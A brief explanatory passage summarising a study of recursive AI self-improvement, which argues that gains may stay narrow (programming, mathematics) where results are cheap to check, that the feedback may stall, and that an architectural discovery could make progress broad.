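Even rapid progress in AI research might not produce a machine that out-thinks people in most fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities that help to improve AI from the broad abilities that other work requires. The narrow abilities are mostly for work that is easy to check, so AI that helps to improve itself could become extremely good at programming and mathematics while progress in biology remained slow.

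The feedback could also end after a short burst, once the parts of AI development that AI hasn't improved account for most of the remaining work. Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making existing models run more efficiently, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test.

But they also describe how narrow progress could become broad. A system optimizing only its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. This architectural improvement could help with biology as much as with programming.
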